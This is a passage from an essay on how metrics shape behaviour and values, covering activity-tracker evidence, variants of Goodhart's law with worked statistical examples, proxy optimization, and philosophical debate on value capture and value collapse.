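Research on activity trackers is similar. *It's like a toxic relationship* (2026), a study of people with mixed feelings about their trackers, cites a review of 39 earlier reviews covering 163,992 participants. In that review, wearing a tracker was associated with about 1,800 more steps a day and roughly a kilogram less body weight. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications* (2026) covers older adults with health conditions, and *Physical activity interventions for older adults* (2026) covers older people more generally. *Effects of the '10,000 Steps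 Duesseldorf' intervention promoting physical activity* (2025) cites an analysis that separates short programmes from long ones. The table gives the extra daily steps reported in each paper.

| Evidence | Extra steps a day at first, or in short programmes | Extra steps later, or in long programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 39 reviews, all ages | about 1,800 | not separated |
| Older adults | 1,297 | not separated |
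| Older adults with health conditions, 37 trials | 1,671 | 1,048 (three trials) |
| 28 trials from before the pandemic | 1,358 (up to 12 weeks) | 522 (over 12 weeks) |

The early gains are fairly consistent across reviews, although the reviews share many of their trials and so don't independently confirm each other. The exact size of the gains is uncertain. The review of 37 trials rated the certainty of its 1,671-step estimate as very low because the trials' results varied so much. Including only the 29 best trials lowers the estimate to 1,497 steps.

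The later gains are much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the figure of 1,048 runs from 963 fewer steps to 3,058 more. *Efficacy of activity tracker-based interventions and their behavioral components* (2026) found gains in seven of ten studies of older adults, but the only long-term trial showed no improvement. The programmes that worked usually combined the tracker with goals or feedback, so counting steps may not account for all of the gains, though some of the unsuccessful programmes included these too.

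If tracking reduced people's wish to walk, they should eventually walk less than if they had never tracked it. A shrinking gain is not enough to show this, because gains also shrink when novelty wears off and people return to their habits. *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function* (2025) is more informative because it compares tracker users with people receiving usual care, both at the end of the programme and later. The tracker users were ahead by 0.58 standard deviations at the end of the programme (15 trials) and by 0.23 at a short-term follow-up (four trials). This is some evidence against a lasting loss of motivation, at least among older adults, but some of them may still have been using their trackers at follow-up.

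Step totals don't show whether people still like walking. *Self-quantification and consumer well-being* (Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 results from 14,578 people and found a correlation of about 0.15 between self-tracking and general well-being. That is weak, accounting for around 2 percent of the variation in well-being, and the individual results differed enormously. Since happier people may also be more inclined to track themselves, the correlation doesn't show that tracking made anyone happier. It was weaker in samples of students, who took part in most of Etkin's experiments. People who tracked themselves also reported more concerns about their bodies, and people with such concerns reported lower well-being. Becoming anxious about one's weight is a different harm from coming to experience walks as work, and an average correlation can hide both.

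### What decides the direction

Measurement seems most likely to spoil activities that people already do for fun. Etkin's reading experiment supports this, as does Cameron and her colleagues' reanalysis of research on rewards, in which rewards helped with dull tasks. This would also explain much of the apparent conflict between Etkin and the tracker trials. An older adult with a heart condition may have been walking very little, and mainly to satisfy her doctor, so she has little pleasure to lose. A device can also make walking more enjoyable. In *Experiences of technology for increasing physical activity of older adults* (2025), which brings together interview studies, one woman reports walking more because her device sets off fireworks at five miles, and says she loves it.

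But some people track activities they love and report loving them no less. Flora and Brown surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 16 at a training camp in Mallorca and 18 in a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer, and on average they said it made cycling more enjoyable and more interesting. On a scale where 4 meant no effect, the average rating for enjoyment was a modest 4.93 in the Mallorca group and 6 among the triathletes. These results refute only the claim that tracking always undermines enjoyment, though Flora and Brown conclude that they refute the broader claim that it undermines enjoyment. Anyone who had quit cycling because the numbers ruined it would not have been at a training camp, and cyclists who have paid for a device have some reason to think well of it.

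The difficulty of the activity may explain why the cyclists differ from Etkin's students. A rider who climbs a hill faster than last year has learned something about herself, as the women who solved maths problems did. What people learn about themselves this way can also be upsetting. *Older adults' experiences of using a wearable activity tracker* describes a woman in a year-long trial whose health was declining. Her tracker made her more aware of how little she was moving, which she found depressing and discouraging, and tailored feedback from a health professional didn't help. The same metric may therefore encourage a beginner but discourage her thirty years later, even if she loves walking as much as ever.

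People probably also mind a measure less if they chose it. Deci and Ryan's theory of motivation predicts this, because it holds that feedback undermines interest when people experience it as controlling. The evidence is thin. *Wellbeing in the Making* (Karapanos, Gouveia and colleagues, 2016) collected experiences from 133 tracker owners, 104 of whom had bought the device to become healthier, measure their activity or overcome barriers to exercise. Many described feeling more in control of their exercise. But the survey had asked for an outstanding positive experience, so it was unlikely to find that trackers make people unhappy.

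Etkin's students, however, enjoyed walking less even though nearly all had agreed to wear the pedometer. Accepting a device from an experimenter is a weak form of choice, made quickly and without giving anything up. Still, the result shows that consent doesn't reliably protect enjoyment. A better test would let some people choose what to measure, give others the same measure without asking them, and leave a third group unmeasured for several months.

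Tracker owners can also lose interest in the number. Those surveyed by Karapanos and colleagues remembered checking their data often at first, at 3.8 on a five-point scale, but rated their current checking at only 2.7. One said that after a while "numbers are just numbers". People who respond this way are at little risk of losing enjoyment or of value capture. But in *I track, therefore I walk*, Attig and Franke (2018) studied 210 tracker users and found signs of dependence, with people less motivated to be active when the tracker wasn't available. Such a person may have stopped enjoying walks, or she may enjoy them as much as ever but feel that a walk without a count is wasted. Etkin measured only the first effect. The second is closer to value capture, and making the count more fun would probably strengthen it.

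## How value collapse differs from Goodhart's law

Value capture and value collapse resemble Goodhart's law, the best-known warning about metrics, because in all three a measure stands in for something richer. But Goodhart's law concerns how well a measure tracks a goal once people pursue the measure, and it can hold even if nobody's values or attention change.

### From monetary policy to examinations

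Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s, when central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Money could be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. The chosen measures then stopped moving steadily with income. *A transactions demand for money*, a Bank of England paper, describes how British equations for the demand for money stopped forecasting with any accuracy after a banking reform in September 1971.

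At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and a property crash might have weakened any such regularity, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. According to the account, this happened because people change their behaviour when the authorities change what they control, and because the authorities are tempted to overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

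Goodhart's law applies only while somebody is pursuing the target. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked about this, using as its main example sterling M3, Britain's preferred measure of the money supply. It said the Chancellor had just set a target for sterling M3 so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, and the measure would presumably become "as good as gold" again.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point about social indicators such as test scores. He argued that the more an indicator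 counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart noted it independently.

People now use the term "Goodhart's law" loosely. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines it as the observation that measuring something changes how people behave. Value capture and value collapse would both fit that definition, but so would a woman happily walking more after buying a step counter.

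### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. A diner who picks the highest-rated restaurant in town is selecting partly for good food and partly for a lucky run of reviews, so dinner will usually be a little worse than the rating suggests.

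In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for high values of a measure pushes it into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did. For example, people who walk more tend to be healthier, but that correlation comes mostly from people who walk moderate distances. Someone who takes it as a reason to walk 60,000 steps a day may injure their feet.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law arises when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, children from homes with many books tend to read well, perhaps because their parents read to them. A father who buys 500 second-hand books and never opens one increases the number of books in the house without doing what may help children read well.

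The adversarial variant requires another person with different aims. For example, a restaurant owner who learns that diners choose by rating can offer a free dessert for a five-star review. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss a story, which they treat as possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Goodhart's own case mostly involved people reacting to a policy, so it fits the causal and adversarial variants best. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law described, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original discussion. The broad definition is still useful for comparison with Nguyen's ideas because it includes a case in which nobody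 reacts to the measure.

### Why the winner disappoints

The restaurant case has a simple mathematical form. Let V be how much the diner would enjoy a restaurant, M its score, and E the error, so that M = V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. An average restaurant then has a V of 0. If a restaurant scores m, her expected enjoyment is

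expected V = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a restaurant that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. It could have reached 4 by being worth 4 and having no error. But if both variances are 1, a worth of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely, because a bell curve makes one very large deviation much rarer than two moderate ones.

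The diner should still choose the highest-scoring restaurant on a list. The table shows what she can expect from that choice when both variances are 1.

| Restaurants on the list | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The winner is worth about half its score however long the list is, but a longer list still gets the diner a better dinner. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states the general rule that, in a model of this kind, the genuine share of the gain stays fixed at the square of the correlation between the measure and the goal. The paper concludes that only better measures help and that stronger selection does not. This is true of the share, but stronger selection still improves the dinner, which is what the diner cares about.

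The score does become less informative among the highest-scoring restaurants. Its correlation with true value is about 0.71 across all restaurants but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent, because their scores are all high and differ little. This resembles Strathern's point about degrees. As selection becomes more extreme, the correlation falls towards zero while the true value of the selected restaurants keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call such a case benign.

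They also drop the assumption that error is independent of true value. If c is the covariance between the two, the fraction becomes (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c). If var(V) is 4 and var(E) is 1, independent errors give a fraction of 0.8. If reviewers tend to overrate the best restaurants, with a covariance of 1, the fraction falls to about 0.71. If they underrate the best and overrate the worst, with a covariance of −1, it rises to 1, and the diner doesn't need to discount a high score.

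Someone who knows these figures can correct for regression. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as probably the easiest to beat, since one can use Bayes' theorem to work out what a score implies about the true value. If every score is equally noisy, the correction lowers the diner's expectations without changing her choice. It can change her choice when some scores are noisier than others, as when one restaurant has three glowing reviews and another has 800 good ones.

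### When an extreme score means very little

Choosing by a metric tends to work well when the distributions involved are bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of choosing this way depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Errors have a heavy tail if enormous ones are rare but still frequent enough to matter.

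Suppose a scientific paper's true worth is anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and its citation score equals that worth plus some error. A reader sees a high score and wants to know whether the paper is excellent (worth 1) or worthless (worth 0). If the score is 50, the error must be 49 if the paper is excellent and 50 if it is worthless. The answer therefore depends on how much more likely an error of 49 is than an error of 50. The table shows this for three kinds of error, using figures chosen for illustration.

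| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (exponent 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 times likelier to be excellent | 2.7 times | 11.3 times |
| 10 | about 13,000 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 | over a billion trillion times | 2.7 times | 1.07 times |

With normal error, a higher score is always stronger evidence of excellence. With exponential error, the evidence stops getting stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, in which further selection is useless but harmless. With power-law error, which has a heavy tail, a score of 50 is almost no evidence, because a freak error would have produced it whether or not the paper was excellent. They call this a strong effect, in which the average worth of the papers a reader picks rises as she becomes more selective, then falls back to what she would have got by choosing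 at random.

A high overall correlation between a measure and its goal gives little protection. In the heavy-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half by the measure can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

These limits assume that true worth is bounded. If a few papers are also vastly more valuable than the rest, a huge score may well reflect real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when true value has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide at the extreme. Even when the error has the heavier tail, harm may appear only when selection is very strict, at about one in four million in one of their examples. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise summarizes this research as showing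 that results get worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

Selecting by a metric can do worse than choosing at random if the worst options have the largest errors. For instance, articles with nothing to report may be the most likely to get an unusually high number of clicks. In an example of this kind by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a heavier tail does not always make the outcome worse.

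These theorems assume particular distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research into how often real measures have such tails. Star ratings can't have them because the scale has a maximum. Citation counts are more likely to, since a few papers receive thousands of times as many citations as a typical one, sometimes for describing a widely used method.

### Metrics that leave something out

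A measure can also fail without random error, because it covers only part of what matters. The philosopher Sven Neth studies this case in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Neth calls it "proxy failure" when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness (x) and beauty (y), so total value is x + y. Resources are limited, and each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the last. Formally, 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below 0. The best achievable result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximizes it, ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began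 with 2 of each, the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

According to the general theorem, maximizing the proxy drives everything it omits to its lowest possible level, as long as resources are limited and more of each feature takes more of them. Neth's condition for this to be worse than doing nothing is that the present state contains some omitted good, and that every achievable state with the minimum of that good is worse than the present. A university department that publishes fairly significant papers probably meets this condition. It might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but not by flooding journals with versions of the same one.

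The theorem describes where maximization ends but doesn't show how soon the harm begins, and most people stop well short of the maximum. For automated agents, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's abilities are limited enough, even though a highly capable agent can cause catastrophe by maximizing a proxy.

Neth's most practical remedy, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires someone who can tell whether true value is rising or falling, even if they can't measure it, and who cares enough to stop.

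### Who can still notice the loss

Chill optimization is a good remedy for Goodhart's law because the people involved still judge by V. The central bankers of the 1970s wanted low inflation before, during and after their experiments with monetary targets. When a target stopped predicting what they cared about, they concluded that the target had failed. The governor of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

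When a metric (M) captures someone's values, she judges success by M rather than by the value it was meant to measure (V). If M rises while V falls, a central banker concludes that the policy has failed, but a walker whose values have been captured thinks she has had a good day. She may know that her knee is getting worse, but she gives that evidence too little weight when deciding whether to stop.

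In value collapse, a walker with a step counter no longer tries anything the counter doesn't measure, so she stops gathering evidence that her value (V) and the metric (M) differ. Chill optimization would not help her, because nothing seems to her to be getting worse.

These differences are less clear in practice. People use proxies because true value is hard to observe, so someone who still cares about V can miss a decline for years. A head teacher who wants pupils to become curious may have no good way to tell whether they are. Unlike someone in value collapse, she would welcome a way to find out, and will probably take notice if a former pupil tells her that school put him off reading.

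In the 2024 paper, Nguyen draws part of this contrast by distinguishing the law school administrators from the captured applicants, though not in terms of Goodhart's law. Neth groups Nguyen's cases with Goodhart's law and asks when, in all of them, maximizing the proxy makes the outcome worse. This approach works well for outcomes, but Neth's model measures every outcome against a fixed standard of true value and does not represent people whose standards change.

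That fixed standard is a problem for treating value collapse as a kind of Goodhart effect. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* objects that the usual framing of the law assumes specific true values to compare with the proxy, and argues that this assumption fails when one tries to work out in detail what humans value. The objection is especially strong for people whose values are still forming. A student who has never decided what she wants from a legal education has no settled V, so there is no definite error in using the ranking as M. Something may still have gone wrong if the ranking keeps her from ever forming a view, but it is a separate question what standard would make that a loss.

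The table shows how the three can come apart.

| Case | Goodhart effect | Capture | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee ties his step counter to a dog to earn a bonus | Yes, by gaming | No | No |
| A diner picks the top-rated restaurant and finds it merely good | Yes, regressional | No | No |
| A woman honestly walks her full count on an injured knee | Yes, extremal | Yes | Not necessarily |
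| A man cares only about reaching 8,000 steps, which keep him healthy | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A runner's own rule about what counts as exercise keeps her from trying anything else | No | No | Yes |
| A student who cares only about her grade average picks easy classes and never discovers pottery | Yes, by gaming | Yes | Yes |

A person can be captured by a metric without gaming it and still produce a Goodhart effect. The woman with the injured knee never cheats, but she pursues her step count so hard that it has become a worse guide to her health. The man with 8,000 steps is important because his case shows capture without a Goodhart effect. His count is still a good guide to his health, and a doctor comparing it with his blood pressure would find nothing wrong, but he would keep walking even if his steps stopped tracking his blood pressure.

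Gaming a metric is also poor evidence about whether someone is captured by it. The employee with the dog knows that the number isn't worth having for its own sake. Some captured people would never cheat, because they have come to value actually walking ten thousand steps. Others care about the displayed total and might shake their step tracker to reach it.

### How each can lead to the other

Goodhart effects can cause value collapse in a group even if nobody's values change at first. Suppose a school has to raise its maths and reading scores and cuts its choir to make time. In Neth's terms, the school has driven an omitted good to its minimum. The head teacher loves music and regrets the decision. Ten years later she has retired, and the younger teachers have never heard the choir. No one argues for bringing it back, because no one knows what it added.

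Incentives may also lead people from gaming a metric to being captured by it. In experiments by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the strategy it represents, continued after the incentives ended. Some law school administrators who at first chased rank reluctantly may have come to believe in it the same way. But people can mistake a measure for a strategy without valuing the measure for itself.

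Capture can make Goodhart effects worse. A captured person pursues the number harder than someone who treats it as a rough guide, and has less reason to stop when other things deteriorate. The harm depends on the measure. A diner who accepts only top-rated restaurants loses nothing if the ratings contain only normal error, but a journal editor who publishes only authors with record citation counts may mostly be selecting authors whose counts are freak errors. If the editor also judges success by citations, the journal's high count will look like proof that the policy works.

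A bad enough Goodhart effect can interrupt value collapse. Once everyone in an office knows that colleagues are tying step counters to dogs, the step ranking loses its appeal, and some people will ask what it was for. Central banks reconsidered their monetary targets partly because the targets had failed so obviously. A metric that people can't game, and that keeps working reasonably well, gives them no such reason to question it. It could therefore be more likely than a crude metric to lead to value collapse, though no experiment seems to have compared the two.

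### Whether a perfect metric would solve both

A step counter that never missed a step would still measure health imperfectly. Goodhart effects would disappear entirely only if M equaled V for every option, however extreme, and stayed equal to it when people tried to manipulate M. The error E would then always be zero, and the fraction in the regressional formula would be 1. Nobody could game such a metric, because the only way to raise it would be to produce more of V.

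Value collapse can happen even when a metric perfectly measures a person's present values. Capture by such a metric would be harmless as long as those values stayed the same, because a woman who cared only about the number would do exactly what she would have done if she had cared about every aspect of her health. But a metric that perfectly measured what she valued about exercise at twenty, when she had only ever run, would give no weight to dancing. She could live by it for twenty years without any Goodhart effect relative to her original values and never find out that she would have loved to dance.

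If a metric also gave the right weight to everything she would come to value after trying it, it would leave nothing out, and value collapse would be impossible by definition. But its designers would have to know, before she had tried dancing, canoeing or any other activity, how much she would come to value it. They could learn some of this from people like her, if enough of those people were not already living by the metric.

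## What is lost when a metric replaces a richer value

When a measure fails in the way Goodhart's law describes, people can say what they have lost, because they still want what the measure used to track. Value capture is more puzzling because it changes what people want. Suppose a man joins an online forum to write things that help other people think. The forum scores every post by readers' votes, and after three years he wants a high score for its own sake. He is good at getting one, so he is doing well by his current values but badly by the ones he had when he joined, and it isn't obvious why the old values should settle whether he is worse off.

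A person's earlier values can't show that a metric has left them worse off just because those values came first. A woman who wanted fame at fifteen and wants to be a good nurse at thirty hasn't lost anything just because her younger self would have been disappointed. Some people captured by a metric, like the undecided law school applicant, had no settled values before it. To show that the forum writer is worse off, a critic needs a standard other than the writer's earlier values.

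### Autonomy, richness and fit

The three possible harms of capture that Nguyen lists would each answer the puzzle differently.

The first loss is autonomy. Perhaps it is good in itself for people to help form their values and to keep control over the details, not just to agree once to a whole package. If so, the forum writer has lost something even if the score suits him perfectly, because the voters now decide what counts as a good post. This answer avoids the puzzle because it doesn't require ranking his old values against his new ones.

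The philosophers who led Nguyen to drop this argument write about relational autonomy, or how people can govern their own lives when others have shaped so much of who they are. One of their cases is a "deferential wife", who sincerely puts her husband's wishes above her own. Anyone who denies that she is autonomous needs a test that she fails. She passes a test of whether she endorses her values, as does the forum writer. She would fail a test of whether she would hold those values without other people's influence, but so would a woman who learned to care about justice from her parents. A test based on the content of the values could separate the two women, but the complaint would then be more about bad values than lost control.

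Nguyen sets the autonomy argument aside only tentatively. He says it is the argument he is most undecided about, and he leaves open whether someone could refine it. In a later footnote in the same paper, he maintains that devices like the Fitbit significantly undermine people's control over their own deliberation, which is hard to reconcile with setting the argument aside.

His second possible answer is that explicit values are poorer than the values they replace, which is the idea behind value collapse. This answer to the puzzle is incomplete. A vote count is certainly a poorer value than the wish to help people think, but the forum writer no longer wants what the count leaves out, so a critic still has to explain why losing it is bad for him.

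Nguyen argues for the third candidate, which is that standardized values fit particular people badly. This argument is based on control over one's values being a means to a life that goes well, so it needs an account of how people find out which values suit them.

### The tailoring argument

Elijah Millgram gives that account in *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview about his work on how people should decide what to do. He thinks adults learn what matters by generalizing from their disappointments and pleasant surprises, a process he calls practical induction. In a review of Millgram's book *Practical Induction*, Buckareff gives the example of a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. This conclusion is a judgement about what to pursue, whereas ordinary induction would lead him to a belief about what stout is like.

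Millgram's own career is a better example, because the lesson was less predictable. He went into philosophy expecting to find lasting solutions that others could build on. He came to think that published solutions mainly give other philosophers something to dismantle. But he found both proposing solutions and dismantling them enormously rewarding, because he understood the problems better afterwards. He ended up valuing philosophy for a different reason than the one that drew him to it.

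Nguyen argues that nobody can live from day to day by a value as abstract as happiness. People need specific goals, such as running a faster marathon or making films that subvert their genre. They can't deduce from the idea of happiness which goals will suit them, so they have to try living by one for a while. Whether they then feel absorbed or bored is evidence of how well the goal suits their temperament and circumstances. Adjusting one's values in response to this evidence is value tailoring, and people who do it tend to end up with values that support a more engaged life.

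Someone whose values have been captured keeps the goal as she received it. The people who designed it could not know how her days would feel, so it will probably suit her less well than one she had adjusted for herself.

Nguyen's climbing shows how this deals with the puzzle. Because he has lived by both values, he can compare chasing difficulty with looking for elegant routes, and prefer the second, without deciding whether his earlier or later values had more authority. He says that some climbers flourish on the difficulty scale, and the argument doesn't imply that they have lost anything. Others climb for the risk, choose easy routes in beautiful country, or climb along the roof of a cave eight feet off the ground. A beginner can't know which of these she will love. By the same standard, the forum writer is worse off if another way of valuing his writing would have given him a more engaged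 life, whatever he wants now.

The argument is harder to apply to people whose values have been captured but who are content. Nguyen accepts that such people exist, and mentions the capitalist who is "all-in for money", energetic and free of inner conflict. Such a person gets no bad feedback. If he is worse off, it is because another life would have gone better, and he can't learn that from how he feels about the only life he has tried.

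A rough calculation suggests how much trying alternatives might be worth. Suppose the fit between a particular climber and different ways of valuing climbing follows a bell curve, and she can judge each fit after a season. If she picks one at random and sticks to it, she can expect an average fit. If she tries two and keeps the better one, she can expect a fit 0.56 standard deviations above average. Three tries raise this to 0.85, and five to 1.16. Suppose also that the standard goal suits most people fairly well, with a fit half a standard deviation above average. She should then prefer it to a single random choice, but she could expect to do slightly better by trying two alternatives and keeping the better one.

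Each further try adds less than the one before and takes another season. Someone who climbs twice a year can sensibly accept the standard goal and save her effort for her marriage or her work. Nguyen's comparison of capture to outsourcing allows for this. The argument is strongest for activities that take up much of someone's life and that different people enjoy for very different reasons.

It also assumes that feelings are decent evidence of fit. Elpidorou, in *The Good of Boredom*, argues that ordinary, passing boredom helps people regulate their lives and can contribute to personal growth. Pismenny (2022), examining his account, questions boredom's practical value. Nguyen's boredom eventually changed the course of his career, but only after he had spent ten years in the profession, according to 99% Invisible. Boredom is also ambiguous. A child who is bored by piano scales may be pursuing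 a goal that doesn't suit her, or she may not be good enough yet to enjoy playing.

### Goals that people write together

Outsiders write institutional metrics and design them for large-scale use, and either fact could explain why the metrics fit badly. Nguyen separates these two explanations with the case of value swamping, in which a goal that people helped write and approve of takes over their reasoning.

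In his story about the humanities departments, creative work dropped off the list of demands even though everyone may have cared about it. Suppose that a goal can stay on the list only if every department would apply it in the same way, and that each department has a 90 percent chance of applying "more creative work" as the others do. The goal then has about a 73 percent chance of staying on the list with three departments, and about a 12 percent chance with twenty. A target for the number of professors stays on in both cases because every department would count professors the same way. The figures are invented and real departments influence each other, but the example shows how a group can lose a goal that no member wanted to give up.

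The story doesn't completely isolate the effect of scale, because the departments were writing demands for the university's administration, which gave outsiders some influence. The turnover of representatives had more to do with scale, because each new representative would have to judge the campaign's progress the same way as the last.

Another of Nguyen's examples suggests that sharing a value on a large scale does no damage without this need for uniform judgement. The writer Jane Jacobs observed that people in dense cities cherish privacy. They avoid unnecessary eye contact and stay out of conversations at the next table, which would seem cold in a village but protects city dwellers from constant social demands. Millions of people share this value, and it suits their circumstances. They developed it by living close together, and nobody has to report how much privacy each district has.

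Swamping also requires that the shared goal take over a person's thinking. A professor can campaign for the agreed number of posts and still look for creative work in candidates when her own department hires. The campaign won't promote creative work, but her values are as rich as before.

### Consent and weakness of will

People who buy a step counter to overcome their laziness seem to gain control over their lives, and it would be odd to call them victims of a device they chose.

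Nguyen replies that the tailoring argument concerns how well a value fits, and consent doesn't improve the fit. He compares capture to accepting the licence agreement on a new phone. The buyer does consent, but he can only accept or refuse the whole document. Similarly, a man can decide to live by his step count, but he can't make an hour of canoeing count towards it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks consent removes the harm, but it doesn't show that the man would be better off without the step counter. Nguyen's argument compares an adopted goal with a carefully tailored one, but a weak-willed man may have no realistic chance of pursuing the tailored goal. If he would otherwise spend his evenings on the sofa, a goal that suits him rather badly could still improve his life.

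There is a limit to what he can sensibly consent to, though, and *The Problem of Self-Creation*, by the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), helps explain it. She considers a smoker who decides, after careful thought, to quit. When the craving comes, the smoker has good reason to stick to his decision without reconsidering it, because he was thinking more clearly when he made it. But she argues that a person's earlier self has no such advantage in acquiring new values. In an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, Callard says that trying to enjoy exercise for the sake of one's health is only "self-cultivation", because it serves a value one already has.

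A man buying his first step counter knows enough to guard against the laziness he will feel at six the next morning, but he has hardly exercised, so he can't judge well what exercise should mean to him in ten years. If the device only gets him moving, he got what he asked for, but if he comes to judge all physical activity by step count, his decision to buy it is little reason to think that change was good for him.

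### Values that come from other people

Another objection is that everyone's values come from outside. Parents and teachers pass on most of them, and nobody thinks a child loses anything by learning kindness from her grandmother.

Nguyen agrees about where values come from and says what matters is what people do with them afterwards. He suspects that the friend who introduced him to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved exactly what she loved in it. Callard describes something similar in people trying to acquire a new value. They rely on mentors who already have it, but less and less over time, as a child learning to ride a bicycle gradually replaces a parent's steadying hand with her own balance. But someone captured by a step counter depends on it as much in the tenth year as in the first.

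But some people never adjust what they receive and seem no worse off. A monk may live for fifty years by an external, explicit rule that governs nearly everything he does, and never want to change it. Nguyen could reply that the monk would have done better with a rule of his own, but that is hard to believe of every contented monk. A more plausible reply is that the rule already fits, because earlier monks lived by it and revised what didn't work. Nguyen himself makes this point about the rules of improvised comedy.

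If so, a ready-made value fits a person badly when its makers have learned little from lives like that person's. Metrics designed for administrators usually have this problem, but a training plan that a running club has adjusted over thirty years may not, even for a new member who follows it exactly. The argument therefore gives people a reason to ask who shaped a value and what they were responding to, which matters more than whether people shaped the value themselves.

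### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill's account of happiness in *Utilitarianism* (1861) poses a harder problem because it makes value capture look like a gain. He argues that people desire only happiness for its own sake, so he has to explain why misers seem to love money, and good people virtue, for their own sake. He answers that happiness has parts. People first want money for what it buys, but through long association they can come to want it for itself, and having it then becomes part of their happiness. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, and ought to happen with virtue.

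On this view, the forum writer may have gained something. He used to care about votes only as a sign that he had helped someone, and now each vote also pleases him in itself. Critics of metrics tend to leave out this benefit. A walker who is delighted to reach her ten thousand steps has a small, reliable daily pleasure that other walkers don't have.

But Mill describes adding a part to happiness, while in capture one value comes to dominate the others. The forum writer has gained if he enjoys votes and still enjoys a hard question. If he no longer cares about hard questions, he has exchanged one pleasure for another, and whether he gained depends on which was better. Mill also accepts acquired desires such as the love of money or fame only up to the point where they do more harm than good to general happiness, because they often make people harmful to others in a way that the love of virtue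 does not.

Mill offers a way to judge the exchange, which is to ask people who know both pleasures which they prefer. A captured person who once loved the richer activity might qualify as a judge, and if he still prefers the score, that is some evidence in its favour. Someone whose values have collapsed doesn't qualify, because he no longer has the experiences he would need to compare. Mill thought people could lose their higher tastes in this way when they lacked the time or opportunity to indulge them, and he warned against treating this as a free choice of the lower pleasure.

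### Whether final values should change

A more radical objection is that people's final values, the things they want for their own sake, should never change. On this view, people should revise their instrumental values whenever they learn more about what works, but they should resist any shift in their final values, just as they would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children.

Capture is worse on this view than on Nguyen's. If helping people think was the forum writer's final value, he has lost the only thing that could make his writing worthwhile. But defenders of the view must also explain the changes that most people welcome, and they usually say that these are only instrumental. On their account, Nguyen always wanted to enjoy himself, and he found that elegant routes were a better way to do it than hard ones.

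Almost any change in a person's values can be described as a new way of pursuing the same underlying value. If a man gives up jazz for poetry and then enters a monastery, saying that he wanted fulfilment all along doesn't help him decide what to try next, and it wouldn't have helped his friends predict it. The specific values that guided his days have changed, and Nguyen's argument is about values of that kind.

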